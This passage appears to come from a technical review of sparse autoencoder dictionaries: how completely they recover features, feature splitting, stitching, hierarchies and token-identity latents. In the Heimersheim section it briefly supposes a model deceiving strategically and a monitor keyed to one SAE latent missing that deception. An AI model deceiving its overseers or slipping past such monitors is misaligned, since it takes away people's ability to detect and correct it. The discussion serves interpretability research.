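Chance matches probably affected the completeness study less, because Templeton and colleagues examined five latents per concept at every dictionary size, whereas the image researchers searched the whole dictionary for each label. A random latent would also rarely get an explanation specific to one vegetable, and chance matches would not explain why the threshold falls in proportion to $1/N$. However, only the same test on an untrained SAE could show how much chance contributed.

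### The recovery principle

Templeton and colleagues found a pattern but offered only a speculative explanation for it. Peng and colleagues derive a similar pattern from assumptions about how a model represents concepts. They postulate that a model builds every representation from a fixed set of $M$ features, which they call atomic. For an input $x$, the model's vector is

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where each column of $A$ is the direction of one atomic feature and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each is present. At most $K$ of them are present in any input. The matrix must also satisfy

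$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\|$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. If two different combinations of $K$ features gave the same vector, the difference between them would be a nonzero $v$ with $Av = 0$, which this condition rules out. The model's vector therefore determines which features are present.

Peng and colleagues prove that the atomic features are the only efficient description of the model's vectors if the inputs also include a sufficiently rich variety of every combination of $K$ features. Any dictionary that reproduces the vectors exactly with fewer directions must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs. This result is about exact reproduction, but a real SAE has too few latents and makes errors.

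The recovery principle covers SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. Let $p_{(j)}$ be the frequency of the $j$-th most common feature in the SAE's training data. For a dictionary of $m$ latents, the total frequency of the features beyond the $m$ most common is

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}.$$

Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible recovers every feature whose frequency is at least $C\,T(m)$, where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. A feature is recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs.

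The bound involves the tail $T(m)$ because an SAE can always keep the $m$ most common features and drop the rest. Its error would then be at most proportional to $T(m)$, so the best SAE does at least as well. An SAE that missed a feature much more frequent than the whole tail would make errors on too many inputs to stay close to that limit. The best SAE may also recover features below the bound, but this isn't guaranteed.

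The theorem also requires the following conditions:

- The SAE must use the right sparsity, with the same limit $K$ on active latents as the model has on active features.
- No two features may always occur together. Whenever one is present, there must be at least some fixed probability that the other is absent.
- The strengths of the active features must vary enough for the SAE to tell their directions apart.

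Ordinary concepts often break the condition on co-occurrence. For example, every mention of a London borough is also a mention of a place in London. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the result for families in which a general feature accompanies each of two specific ones. If the family is common enough, the SAE still recovers when each of the three features is active, though not necessarily its exact direction. Each family takes up three latents, so the relevant tail is the families beyond the $m/3$ most common.

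These guarantees cover few features. If frequencies are proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of features proportional to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 362 features for a dictionary of 131,072 latents if $\alpha = 2$, and about 7 if $\alpha = 1.2$. If frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, the tail's total frequency is about $\ln(M/m)$ times that of the most common feature, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the dictionary is almost as large as the set of features. The theorem supports the view that the most common features are recovered first, but it doesn't imply the $1/N$ threshold from the completeness study.

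Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak and report that SAEs do much better in simulations. They generated data from 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time, and trained TopK dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. When feature frequencies fell off moderately steeply and the sparsity was set correctly, an average of 94–96% of the latents in each smaller dictionary had a match with a similar activation pattern in every larger one. SAEs don't always do this well on artificial data, as their failures in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed.

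### Tests on text-embedding models

The theory makes three predictions about trained SAEs. Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one. Two SAEs trained on different texts should share latents for the features that are frequent in both sets of texts. A large enough dictionary should have latents for general concepts and for the more specific concepts they include.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. The researchers trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from 13 collections of questions, answers and passages. They measured frequency as a share of texts, whereas in the completeness study it was a share of tokens. They suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream of a language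 model.

In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between writing directions. Matching latents by when they fired instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Two dictionaries of the same size also differ if training starts from different random numbers. For Gemini, 87% of latents matched across two such runs at 4,096 latents, so the 72.6% that persisted in larger dictionaries was much of the possible overlap. At 32,768 latents, only 54.5% matched between runs, and 48.5% persisted in both larger dictionaries.

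Peng and colleagues also compared how often persistent and other latents fired strongly, because persistence alone doesn't show that frequency decides which latents persist. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. The relation was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. Larger dictionaries also had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, with a longer tail of rare ones. This tail is partly expected, because mean firing frequency falls when dictionary size grows faster than the number of latents active per input.

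The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of text. Two mixtures divided the text collections by whether they were built from Wikipedia, two divided them at random, and the fifth contained all of them. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across any two mixtures. For comparison, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Typically about 1% of those directions matched, and at most 15% did. The latents that matched tended to be frequent in both texts, as the theory predicts. Some latents may have failed to match more because of randomness in training than because of the change of text.

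Peng and colleagues compared general and specific concepts using labelled words, cities and species, where specific labels imply general ones: a word that begins with "ab" also begins with "a", and a city in Kenya is also in Africa. For each label, they chose the best latent on half of the data and measured its F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. Scoring on separate data reduces chance matches, but a comparison with an untrained SAE would also be useful here.

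Some general concepts disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. In Gemini's dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on 88–100% of words beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" still fired on every "ah" word, but on only 24% of "ab" words, 34% of "ap" words and 39% of "as" words. Those three groups now had latents of their own. In the dictionary of 131,072 latents, a general latent again fired on 93–100% of the words in each group, alongside four specific latents.

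Peng and colleagues explain this with an example about pets. Suppose a model has features for pets, cats and dogs, and the pet feature is active whenever either of the other two is. If the SAE has only one latent for all three, the best choice is a mixture that fires for any pet. With two latents, it does better with one for cats and one for dogs, each with the pet direction mixed in, and neither fires for all pets. With three, it can represent each feature separately, but reconstructing a cat then requires two active latents instead of one.

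The number of active latents may matter more than the size of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per text in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 in the next three sizes, and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in smaller dictionaries, the dip in the general latents disappeared. They suspect that Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet also had too strong a sparsity penalty. If so, those dictionaries may lack latents for some general concepts that are common enough to have them.

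## The view that larger dictionaries subdivide common concepts

Separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" words replaced the Gemini dictionary's general latent for words beginning with "a", so the dictionary gained latents without covering any new words. This kind of feature splitting leaves fewer latents for rare concepts.

### Families of latents across dictionary sizes

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied splitting in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on those neurons' activations. They call the latents "features", hence the term "feature splitting".

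The dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It seemed to fire on every base64 token. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Together they covered about the same tokens as the original latent. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

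These latents also affect the model's next-token predictions differently. The latent for digits makes another digit less likely, because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes general words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. The dictionary of 16,384 latents had separate ones for "the" in machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and in abstract algebra, which does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts. Some latents in a larger dictionary combine parts of several latents from a smaller one, so the families don't form neat trees.

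Templeton and colleagues also found splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the 1-million-latent dictionary split into two latents in the 4-million-latent dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-latent dictionary. The number of alive latents also grew about elevenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, so the San Francisco latents remained roughly the same share of the alive latents.

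One family isn't enough to show that this is typical, but it complicates the interpretation of the completeness study. If every concept received latents in proportion to its frequency, the frequency needed for a first latent would fall in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of alive latents. The completeness study found this trend, but proportional allocation would produce it without Zipf's law or a strict order of frequency.

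The level of the threshold limits how far common concepts can split. If they split until all latents fired equally often, each latent would fire on a share L0/$N$ of tokens. With an L0 of 200, each latent would fire 200 times as often as a concept that occurs once in $N$ tokens, so that concept would have no latent of its own. But in Claude's dictionaries, about half of the tested concepts near a frequency of 1/$N$ had one, so splitting must stop well before all latents fire equally often.

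### Why splitting a common concept can reduce the loss

Suppose a common concept has two equally frequent variants, whose directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $c$. The best single latent for both writes along their average direction, and the squared error it leaves on each occurrence is

$$\frac{1-c}{2}.$$

If $c = 0.8$, the error is 0.1, and giving each variant its own latent removes it. A concept of the same strength that the dictionary doesn't capture at all has an error of 1. Adding a latent for the missing concept therefore removes ten times as much error per occurrence, but splitting the common concept removes more in total if it occurs more than ten times as often as the missing one.

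The assumption that a general latent points in the average direction of more specific ones is realistic for at least one family of concepts, the days of the week. Bussmann and Leask report in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* that a weekday latent in a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents lay close to the mean of the latents for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152.

The sparsity penalty adds a second reason to use latents on common concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. If there are nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. The three extra latents make the description sparser without adding a colour or a shape.

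Suppose the two features of a blue square have perpendicular directions of length 1. Under the L1 rule, two separate latents incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. A combined latent has a direction of length $\sqrt{2}$ and incurs $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, which saves $0.59\lambda$ each time the two features occur together. The table compares adding this combined latent with other uses of one extra latent, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and invented frequencies. The savings include the change in the sparsity penalty.

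| Use of one extra latent | Occurrences per million tokens | Saving per occurrence | Saving per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing concept | 200 | 0.9 | 180 |
| Split a common concept, $c = 0.8$ | 1,000 | 0.095 | 95 |
| Combine two features that often occur together | 1,000 | 0.059 | 59 |
| Add a rarer missing concept | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Split one variant again, $c = 0.98$ | 500 | 0.0095 | 5 |

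Here the SAE should first add the more frequent missing concept, then split and combine common ones, then add the rarer missing concept, and only then make the second split. That split comes last because the variant occurs half as often as the whole concept and its own variants differ less. How far splitting delays rare concepts therefore depends on how quickly the differences within common concepts shrink with each split. They may shrink very slowly for a concept that varies continuously, which many latents can tile.

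### Stitching dictionaries together

An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so researchers can copy a latent from one dictionary into another trained on the same layer. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information the other dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the other dictionary probably represented that information already, and the combined output now includes it twice.

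Bussmann and Leask used this method, which they call stitching, on eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They added each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent dictionary, one at a time. They called a latent *novel* if its writing direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary, and a *reconstruction* latent otherwise.

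| Type of latent | Total | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

The larger dictionary had a novel latent for the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller dictionary, for words such as "suggest" and "note", had a similarity of only 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent fired, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

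Novel latents made up 43% of the larger dictionary in this pair. Bussmann and Leask give overall figures of about 35% novel and 65% reconstruction. Most reconstruction latents only replace latents that the smaller dictionary already had, so these figures are weaker evidence for subdivision than they seem. The larger dictionary had 768 more latents than the smaller one. It used 879 latents to cover roughly what the smaller dictionary covered with 768, a net increase of 111, and the other 657 were novel. By this count, about 86% of the extra capacity went to new information. If another dictionary doubled in size and 35% of the larger version's latents were novel, the share would be 70%.

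The count depends heavily on the similarity threshold, which Bussmann and Leask describe as somewhat arbitrary. Almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error, so some of them carried new information. The novel group may also include latents produced by splitting. If seven latents have a similarity of 0.4 with one another, each has a similarity of just under 0.7 with their average. All seven would count as novel even if they had replaced a single latent that pointed in the direction of that average. Differences between training runs are a smaller concern, because 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size.

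Reconstruction latents mainly make the description sparser. Leask and colleagues linked latents whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced the smaller dictionary's latents in each linked group with the larger dictionary's. Most replacements raised the error when made individually, but nearly all lowered L0. By contrast, adding the 657 novel latents cut the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% gap between the two dictionaries, but raised its L0 from 35 to about 53, compared with 39.5 for the larger dictionary.

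Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure on dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B. This time, latents stopped improving the smaller dictionary at a similarity of about 0.4 instead of 0.7. The researchers could again move smoothly from one dictionary to the other by adding novel latents and then exchanging the rest.

These experiments show that a larger dictionary both adds information and describes what a smaller dictionary already captures in finer detail. They don't establish that the added information concerns rarer concepts, because they classify latents by direction, not frequency.

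### Whether split latents are basic units

Splitting could reveal distinctions that the model makes, or it could result from SAE training. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A small dictionary would then summarise each cluster with one latent, and a larger one would separate the features within a cluster.

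On another account, a latent for "the" in physics combines two more basic features, one for "the" and one for physics. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their sparsity penalty may encourage such combinations, but suspect that the model makes some of them itself. A combined feature lets the model predict which words follow "the" in physics more precisely than separate features would, since with those it could only add the words that tend to follow "the" to the words that are common in physics.

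To look for combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the writing directions of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to approximate each direction. It broke down the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

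To test the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they matched. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar size. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from ordinary dictionaries and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE perform only slightly worse. Much of what a large dictionary represents with narrow latents is therefore a combination of what a small dictionary represents with broad ones.

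Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find *canonical* units, meaning a unique, complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. Smaller dictionaries are incomplete because they lack the information in novel latents, and many latents in larger dictionaries can be broken down. The researchers recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

They also tested single latents on eight classification datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment and identifying languages. The accuracy of the best single latent didn't rise consistently with dictionary size. Adding latents for missing concepts shouldn't make an existing latent less accurate, but splitting a general latent into narrower ones could.

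The evidence that features aren't basic units is weaker than the evidence that dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the writing directions, and the other 45% may contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Even a complete decomposition wouldn't prove that the model lacks a separate Einstein feature. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features with similar effects on the output have similar directions, so an Einstein feature could share parts of its direction with features for physics and Germany.

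General latents reappeared in the largest dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained, which also suggests that some broad units disappear only at certain sizes and sparsity settings. Leask and colleagues studied two language models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than Anthropic's largest. They leave open whether canonical units exist.

### Feature counts that stop growing

If splitting never ended, the number of things that SAEs appear to find in a model would keep growing with the dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on a small network with 64 hidden neurons. The network learned three tasks, each of which was to decide whether four bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The researchers trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents, which is half to 16 times the width of the hidden layer.

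They didn't simply count latents. They took $p_i$ to be latent $i$'s share of the total activation across all latents and inputs, and calculated the number of effective features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If 100 latents have equal shares, $F$ is 100. If a few latents account for most of the activation, $F$ is much lower than the number of latents.

$F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity coefficient was 0.1 or more, but at 0.01 it kept growing over the whole range of sizes, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features entirely. A strong enough penalty can therefore stop $F$ from growing when the network has a limited number of features to find.

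$F$ increases much more when common latents split than when rare ones are added. Splitting each of 100 equal latents into two equal halves raises $F$ from 100 to 200. Adding 100 rare latents to the original 100 instead, each with a thousandth of an original latent's activation, raises $F$ only to about 101. A plateau in $F$ is therefore evidence that common features have stopped splitting, but the dictionary could still be adding rare concepts.

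The result is harder to apply to language models. Three small parity tasks contain nothing like the many contexts of "the", and language models may represent far more distinctions than any current dictionary can hold. Sparsity may also affect two kinds of splitting in opposite ways, so there may be no single value of the coefficient $\lambda$ that prevents both. A weak penalty does little to stop an SAE from spreading one feature over several latents that fire together. Combined latents such as "blue square" reduce the sparsity term of the loss by an amount proportional to $\lambda$, so a strong penalty encourages them more.

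### Hierarchies within one dictionary

Repeated splitting might produce families of latents within a dictionary, with broad latents above narrower ones. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for such families in six types of SAE. They worked with images, not text, and used activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the image-processing part of Google's Gemma 4 E2B.

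For most of the SAE types, the researchers built the hierarchy from how often latents fired together. They placed a narrow latent under a broader one if the broader latent was usually active when the narrow one was. They then checked whether images that activated the narrow latent were more alike than images that activated the broad one, and whether narrow latents in the same group had related meanings.

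A standard TopK dictionary for CLIP passed both checks. About a third of its latents belonged to the hierarchy, in 225 groups with an average of 13 narrower latents each. Nearly all the groups had only two levels, and 80 of the 2,120 latents in the hierarchy were at the third level or deeper. When a broad latent fired, its narrower latents seldom did, so they covered only part of its range. In contrast, the three base64 latents covered nearly everything the original latent had covered.

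These results suggest that subdivision is common but limited. However, the method can find a family only if the broad latent still fires alongside the narrow ones. It can miss a divided concept if splitting removes the broad latent, or if absorption stops the broad latent from firing when a narrow one does. Some of the other two-thirds of latents could belong to families the method missed.

The depth of the hierarchy also depends on how researchers train the SAE. One design, which learns to reconstruct the same activations at several levels of sparsity at once, produced hierarchies five or six levels deep for CLIP, with 1,147 of 3,341 latents at the third level or below. Another design imposed two levels from the start, but its broad latents were no more general in meaning than the narrow ones beneath them.

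Even a family of latents that passes the checks may not share a concept. In one hierarchy for CLIP, a latent for "pool" sat above latents for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and billiard tables don't look alike, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to their shared name, which CLIP learned from text paired with images.

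## The view that dictionaries mirror the commonest tokens in their training text

In CLIP's dictionary, one latent covers both swimming pools and billiards because they share the name "pool". Words can influence a language model's dictionary more directly, because every activation vector in the SAE's training data belongs to a particular token and carries information about it. A latent for a common token therefore reduces the reconstruction error on many of these vectors. On this view, many latents exist because they reduce error in this way, and they reflect which tokens were common in the SAE's training text more than how the model works.

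### Heimersheim's objection

In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Stefan Heimersheim worries, but is not confident, that an SAE finds some latents only because a concept is common in the SAE's data, and not because the model uses that concept. In a toy model of superposition, the network's only task is to store features, so an SAE naturally finds the same directions that the network uses. A language model has a different task, so an SAE that compresses its activations well may learn directions that play no part in the model's own computation.

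If a developer trains a language model on text that excludes Wikipedia, and a researcher then trains an SAE for it on text that includes Wikipedia, Heimersheim expects the SAE to have latents for Wikipedia's citation syntax or its neutral style, even though nothing in the model's training would have led it to dedicate a direction to either. He also imagines an SAE trained on activations from a model playing Civilization and Risk. The SAE might have a latent for strategic deception even if the model relies on a broader feature for power dynamics. Anyone monitoring that latent would then miss deception that arose from the broader feature in other settings.

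Heimersheim doesn't mind if the dictionary lacks a concept because the SAE's training text lacked it, since the model still has the feature. He also doubts that training the SAE on the model's own training text would solve the problem, because the model probably uses many of the concepts that are common in that text, but not necessarily all of them.

### The imbalance of short token sequences

The most detailed evidence for this view concerns single tokens and short token sequences. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue that these take up much of a typical dictionary. They got the idea while browsing Neuronpedia, a public collection of latents, where the vast majority seemed to respond to tokens and not to context.

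Their explanation starts from the fact that attention covers no later tokens, so the activation vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The second vector in a training sequence depends on the opening marker and one token, the third on the marker and two tokens, and so on. The SAE's training data therefore contain these short sequences in proportion to their frequency in text. In OpenWebText, many occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same kind.

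However, only one vector in a training sequence of 256 tokens depends on a single token. The imbalance matters mainly because later vectors resemble those of short sequences. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the final vectors of 38,000 prompts with the vectors the model produces for each vocabulary token on its own. More than 20% of the time, the closest match was the prompt's last token or a near-identical one, such as "the" for "The". This held at every layer of every model they tested, including Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the vector.

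The approximation has low squared error, which is what an SAE minimises. The two researchers' longer post, *Tokenized SAEs: Infusing per-token biases*, adds that the model predicts the next token less accurately when it uses the approximation. An SAE can therefore reduce its error a lot by reconstructing the last token or two and still lose information that matters to the model's predictions.

Frequency also affects how well an SAE reconstructs each token. Dooms and Wilhelm studied RES-JB, a public set of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents per layer. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the reconstruction error on a single token fell as the token's frequency in OpenWebText rose. More common sequences also activated fewer latents. The error fell less steeply with frequency for pairs of tokens, perhaps because common pairs consist of common tokens that the dictionary already reconstructs well.

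### How many latents signal a single token

A token-identity latent mainly signals which token is present, whatever the context. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of the latents in medium-sized dictionaries such as RES-JB reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens (a latent can be in both groups).

They ran each vocabulary token through the model with only the opening marker before it. In layer 8, 76% of the latents responded to at least one token. They then checked whether these responses predicted which tokens would activate the latents in general. The token with the strongest response was a correct prediction for 39% of the responsive latents, and at least one token was correct for 66%. These figures are about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary, and the estimate of 35–45% falls between them.

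The researchers also labelled the first 21 latents in layer 8 by hand. Nine each responded to a single token, such as "recipe" or "told", and four each responded to a group of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

A latent that responds to an isolated token may still depend on context. For example, a latent for cooking might fire on "recipe" alone and also on many other words in a passage about food. Some layer-8 latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that these latents had more interesting meanings.

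A stricter definition gives a much lower count. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined each latent's 20 strongest activations. They counted a latent as single-token if its highest activation exceeded the second by at least 30% of the highest value, one token and its variants filled at least 60% of the 20 places, and that token began a word. In the RES-JB dictionaries, 364 latents passed, which is 0.12% of the 294,912 latents across all 12 layers. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide the total for all 12 layers by the size of one layer's dictionary.

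Only one of the 364 latents was in layer 8, where the other estimate implies roughly 9,000 to 11,000. Much of the difference comes from the definitions. Dropping the requirement that the token begin a word raises the total from 364 to 4,227. The first requirement may also exclude the most consistent token-identity latents, because a latent that fires equally strongly on every "told" has two nearly equal highest activations and could fail it.

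If dictionaries simply mirrored the commonest tokens, single-token latents should be concentrated among them. In layer 0 of GPT-2, Cho and colleagues found that two-thirds of these latents were for tokens of middling frequency, and very few were for the top thousand. But the frequency bands contain very different numbers of tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and layer 0 had 331 single-token latents, which gives these rates:

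| Frequency rank | Tokens in band | Share of single-token latents | Latents per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 19 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 66.5% | 24 |
| Beyond 10,000 | 40,257 | 27.8% | 2.3 |

The 10,000 most common tokens had roughly ten times as many latents each as rarer ones, but the top 1,000 had no more per token than the next 9,000. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model handles very common function words through context, while rare tokens have to share latents. Their definition also excludes word fragments, some of which are very common.

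Dooms and Wilhelm found that as GPT-2 dictionaries grew larger, each latent responded to fewer individual tokens. The most common tokens had their own latents, while less common tokens with similar meanings shared them. This resembles the view that larger dictionaries add concepts in order of frequency, except that here they add tokens rather than concepts.

The share of latents that resemble tokens may nevertheless fall in large enough dictionaries. Replying to a comment on their post, the researchers said that up to 66% of latents in smaller dictionaries resembled a token's vector, compared with about 25% in a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The larger dictionary also had more dead latents, which could explain part of the drop.

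Latents that appear to represent something abstract can also depend on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines the top-ranked candidates for reasoning latents. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30–78% of them scored above 0.5 on a measure of how concentrated their activation was on a small set of tokens.

### A lookup table for tokens

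If token identity takes up latents that could represent something else, one remedy is to supply it separately. Dooms and Wilhelm add a table to the SAE with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t),$$

where $t$ is the token at the current position and $W_{lookup}(t)$ is its vector in the table. The encoder still receives the full activation vector, so researchers need the table only when they want the reconstruction. The latents then have to supply only what the token's vector leaves out, which is mostly context.

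Each token's vector in the table starts from the activation vector $A(t)$ that the model produces for that token after the opening marker alone. The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, which makes the SAE roughly reproduce its input. Together, the two could count the token twice, so Dooms and Wilhelm divide the work between them:

$$W_{lookup}(t) = \alpha\,A(t), \qquad W_{enc} = (1-\alpha)\,W_{dec}^{T}.$$

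An $\alpha$ of 0.5 worked well in all their experiments. They also estimated $\alpha$ during training from the overlap between the table's current and original vectors. The estimate settled at 0.5–0.6 in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 and at 0.40–0.45 in Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model. Because the final value depended on the starting value, it doesn't reliably measure how much of an activation is token identity.

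The table also needs a higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE. On each token, training updates only one vector in the table but every active latent. Multiplying the table's learning rate by L0 would make up for this in theory, but an even higher rate worked better. The researchers used 0.01, up to 100 times the rate for the rest of the SAE.

They tested the method on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 12,288 latents and about 300 million tokens of training text. The SAEs with a table needed about 25% fewer active latents for the same reconstruction quality. Across layers 5 to 11, these SAEs reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times faster. Training on a given amount of text took only 3–5% longer.

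The researchers also ran a smaller test on Pythia-1.4B with 50 active latents per token. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the proportional rise in next-token prediction loss.

| Pythia-1.4B layer | Ordinary TopK | With lookup table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

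The table helped at all three layers, but its relative benefit shrank with depth, as you would expect if later layers contain more information about context. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the figures are provisional, although Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign that the ordinary SAEs were catching up with the ones that used the table.

In the SAEs with a table, single tokens strongly activated fewer than 5% of latents. The researchers also scored latents blind, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The table raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK and from 1.1 to 2.9 for a standard SAE. The researchers scored only 20 latents per dictionary and call the results preliminary. One latent responded to movie storylines, but others still responded to short sequences such as "shown that", which a table of single tokens can't capture.

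The table may not be the best use of the extra capacity. Its 50,257 vectors add about four times as many directions as the SAE has latents. A commenter on the post asked for a comparison with an ordinary SAE of similar total size. The researchers replied that an SAE with a table and 6,144 latents outperformed an ordinary one with 49,152, but the ordinary SAE had trained on only 130 million tokens and was improving slightly faster at the end of training. The tokenized SAEs also had up to twice as many dead latents as TopK SAEs.

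The results also don't show that the freed latents represent rarer concepts, because the researchers measured how complex the latents were, not how often their concepts occur. Such a table could let the SAE represent a London borough missing from its dictionary, or it could give the SAE more latents for common contexts.

### Removing single-token latents

Cho and colleagues tested whether single-token latents affect the model's output. They studied 3.9 million latents from six models and three families of SAEs, which are sets of dictionaries that share a training recipe. The families are Google's Gemma Scope, which they group with RES-JB; Llama Scope; and a set of BatchTopK dictionaries from the research community.

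To remove latent $i$, the researchers subtract its contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation vector wherever the latent fires, then let the model continue running. They compare the model's score for the latent's token with the score in an unaltered run. As controls, they remove other latents that fire about as strongly.

These tests used latents whose writing directions matched one of the model's token embeddings much better than any other. Removing these latents lowered the matched token's score significantly more than removing the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE family.

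Part of this effect comes from how the latents were chosen. Some models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so removing a direction close to a token's embedding directly lowers that token's score. To check for this, Cho and colleagues compared the latents with others that matched an embedding equally well. The effect remained significant in eight of the nine cases.

However, removing a latent often had only a small effect on its token's score. Content nouns accounted for about half of the latents, and removing one changed the score by more than 0.1 in only 13% of cases, compared with 38% for function words and 58% for numbers.

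The effect also depended on depth. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a latent in the last quarter of the layers lowered its token's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter, but removing an early latent disrupted later layers more. A token-identity latent near the input may therefore carry information that later layers use, while one near the output affects the choice of the next token.

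The layers where single-token latents occur are harder to establish. In GPT-2, 91% of them were in layer 0, before attention had added context, while in Gemma 2 2B no layer had more than 6%. But the GPT-2 count used the test on strongest activations, and the Gemma count used the comparison with embeddings, which accepts only latents above the 99th percentile of their own layer. That rule limits the selection to about 1% of each layer's latents, which partly explains the even spread across Gemma's layers.

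Redundancy differed between the SAE families. When the researchers removed a Llama Scope latent, its token's rank among the model's candidates at that layer stayed within twice its previous value 96–98% of the time. For Gemma Scope, the figure was 62–71% in the Gemma 2 models and 91% in Gemma 3 1B. If a token keeps its rank, other latents, or parts of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, must also carry information about it, so a count of single-token latents could understate how much of the dictionary represents tokens.

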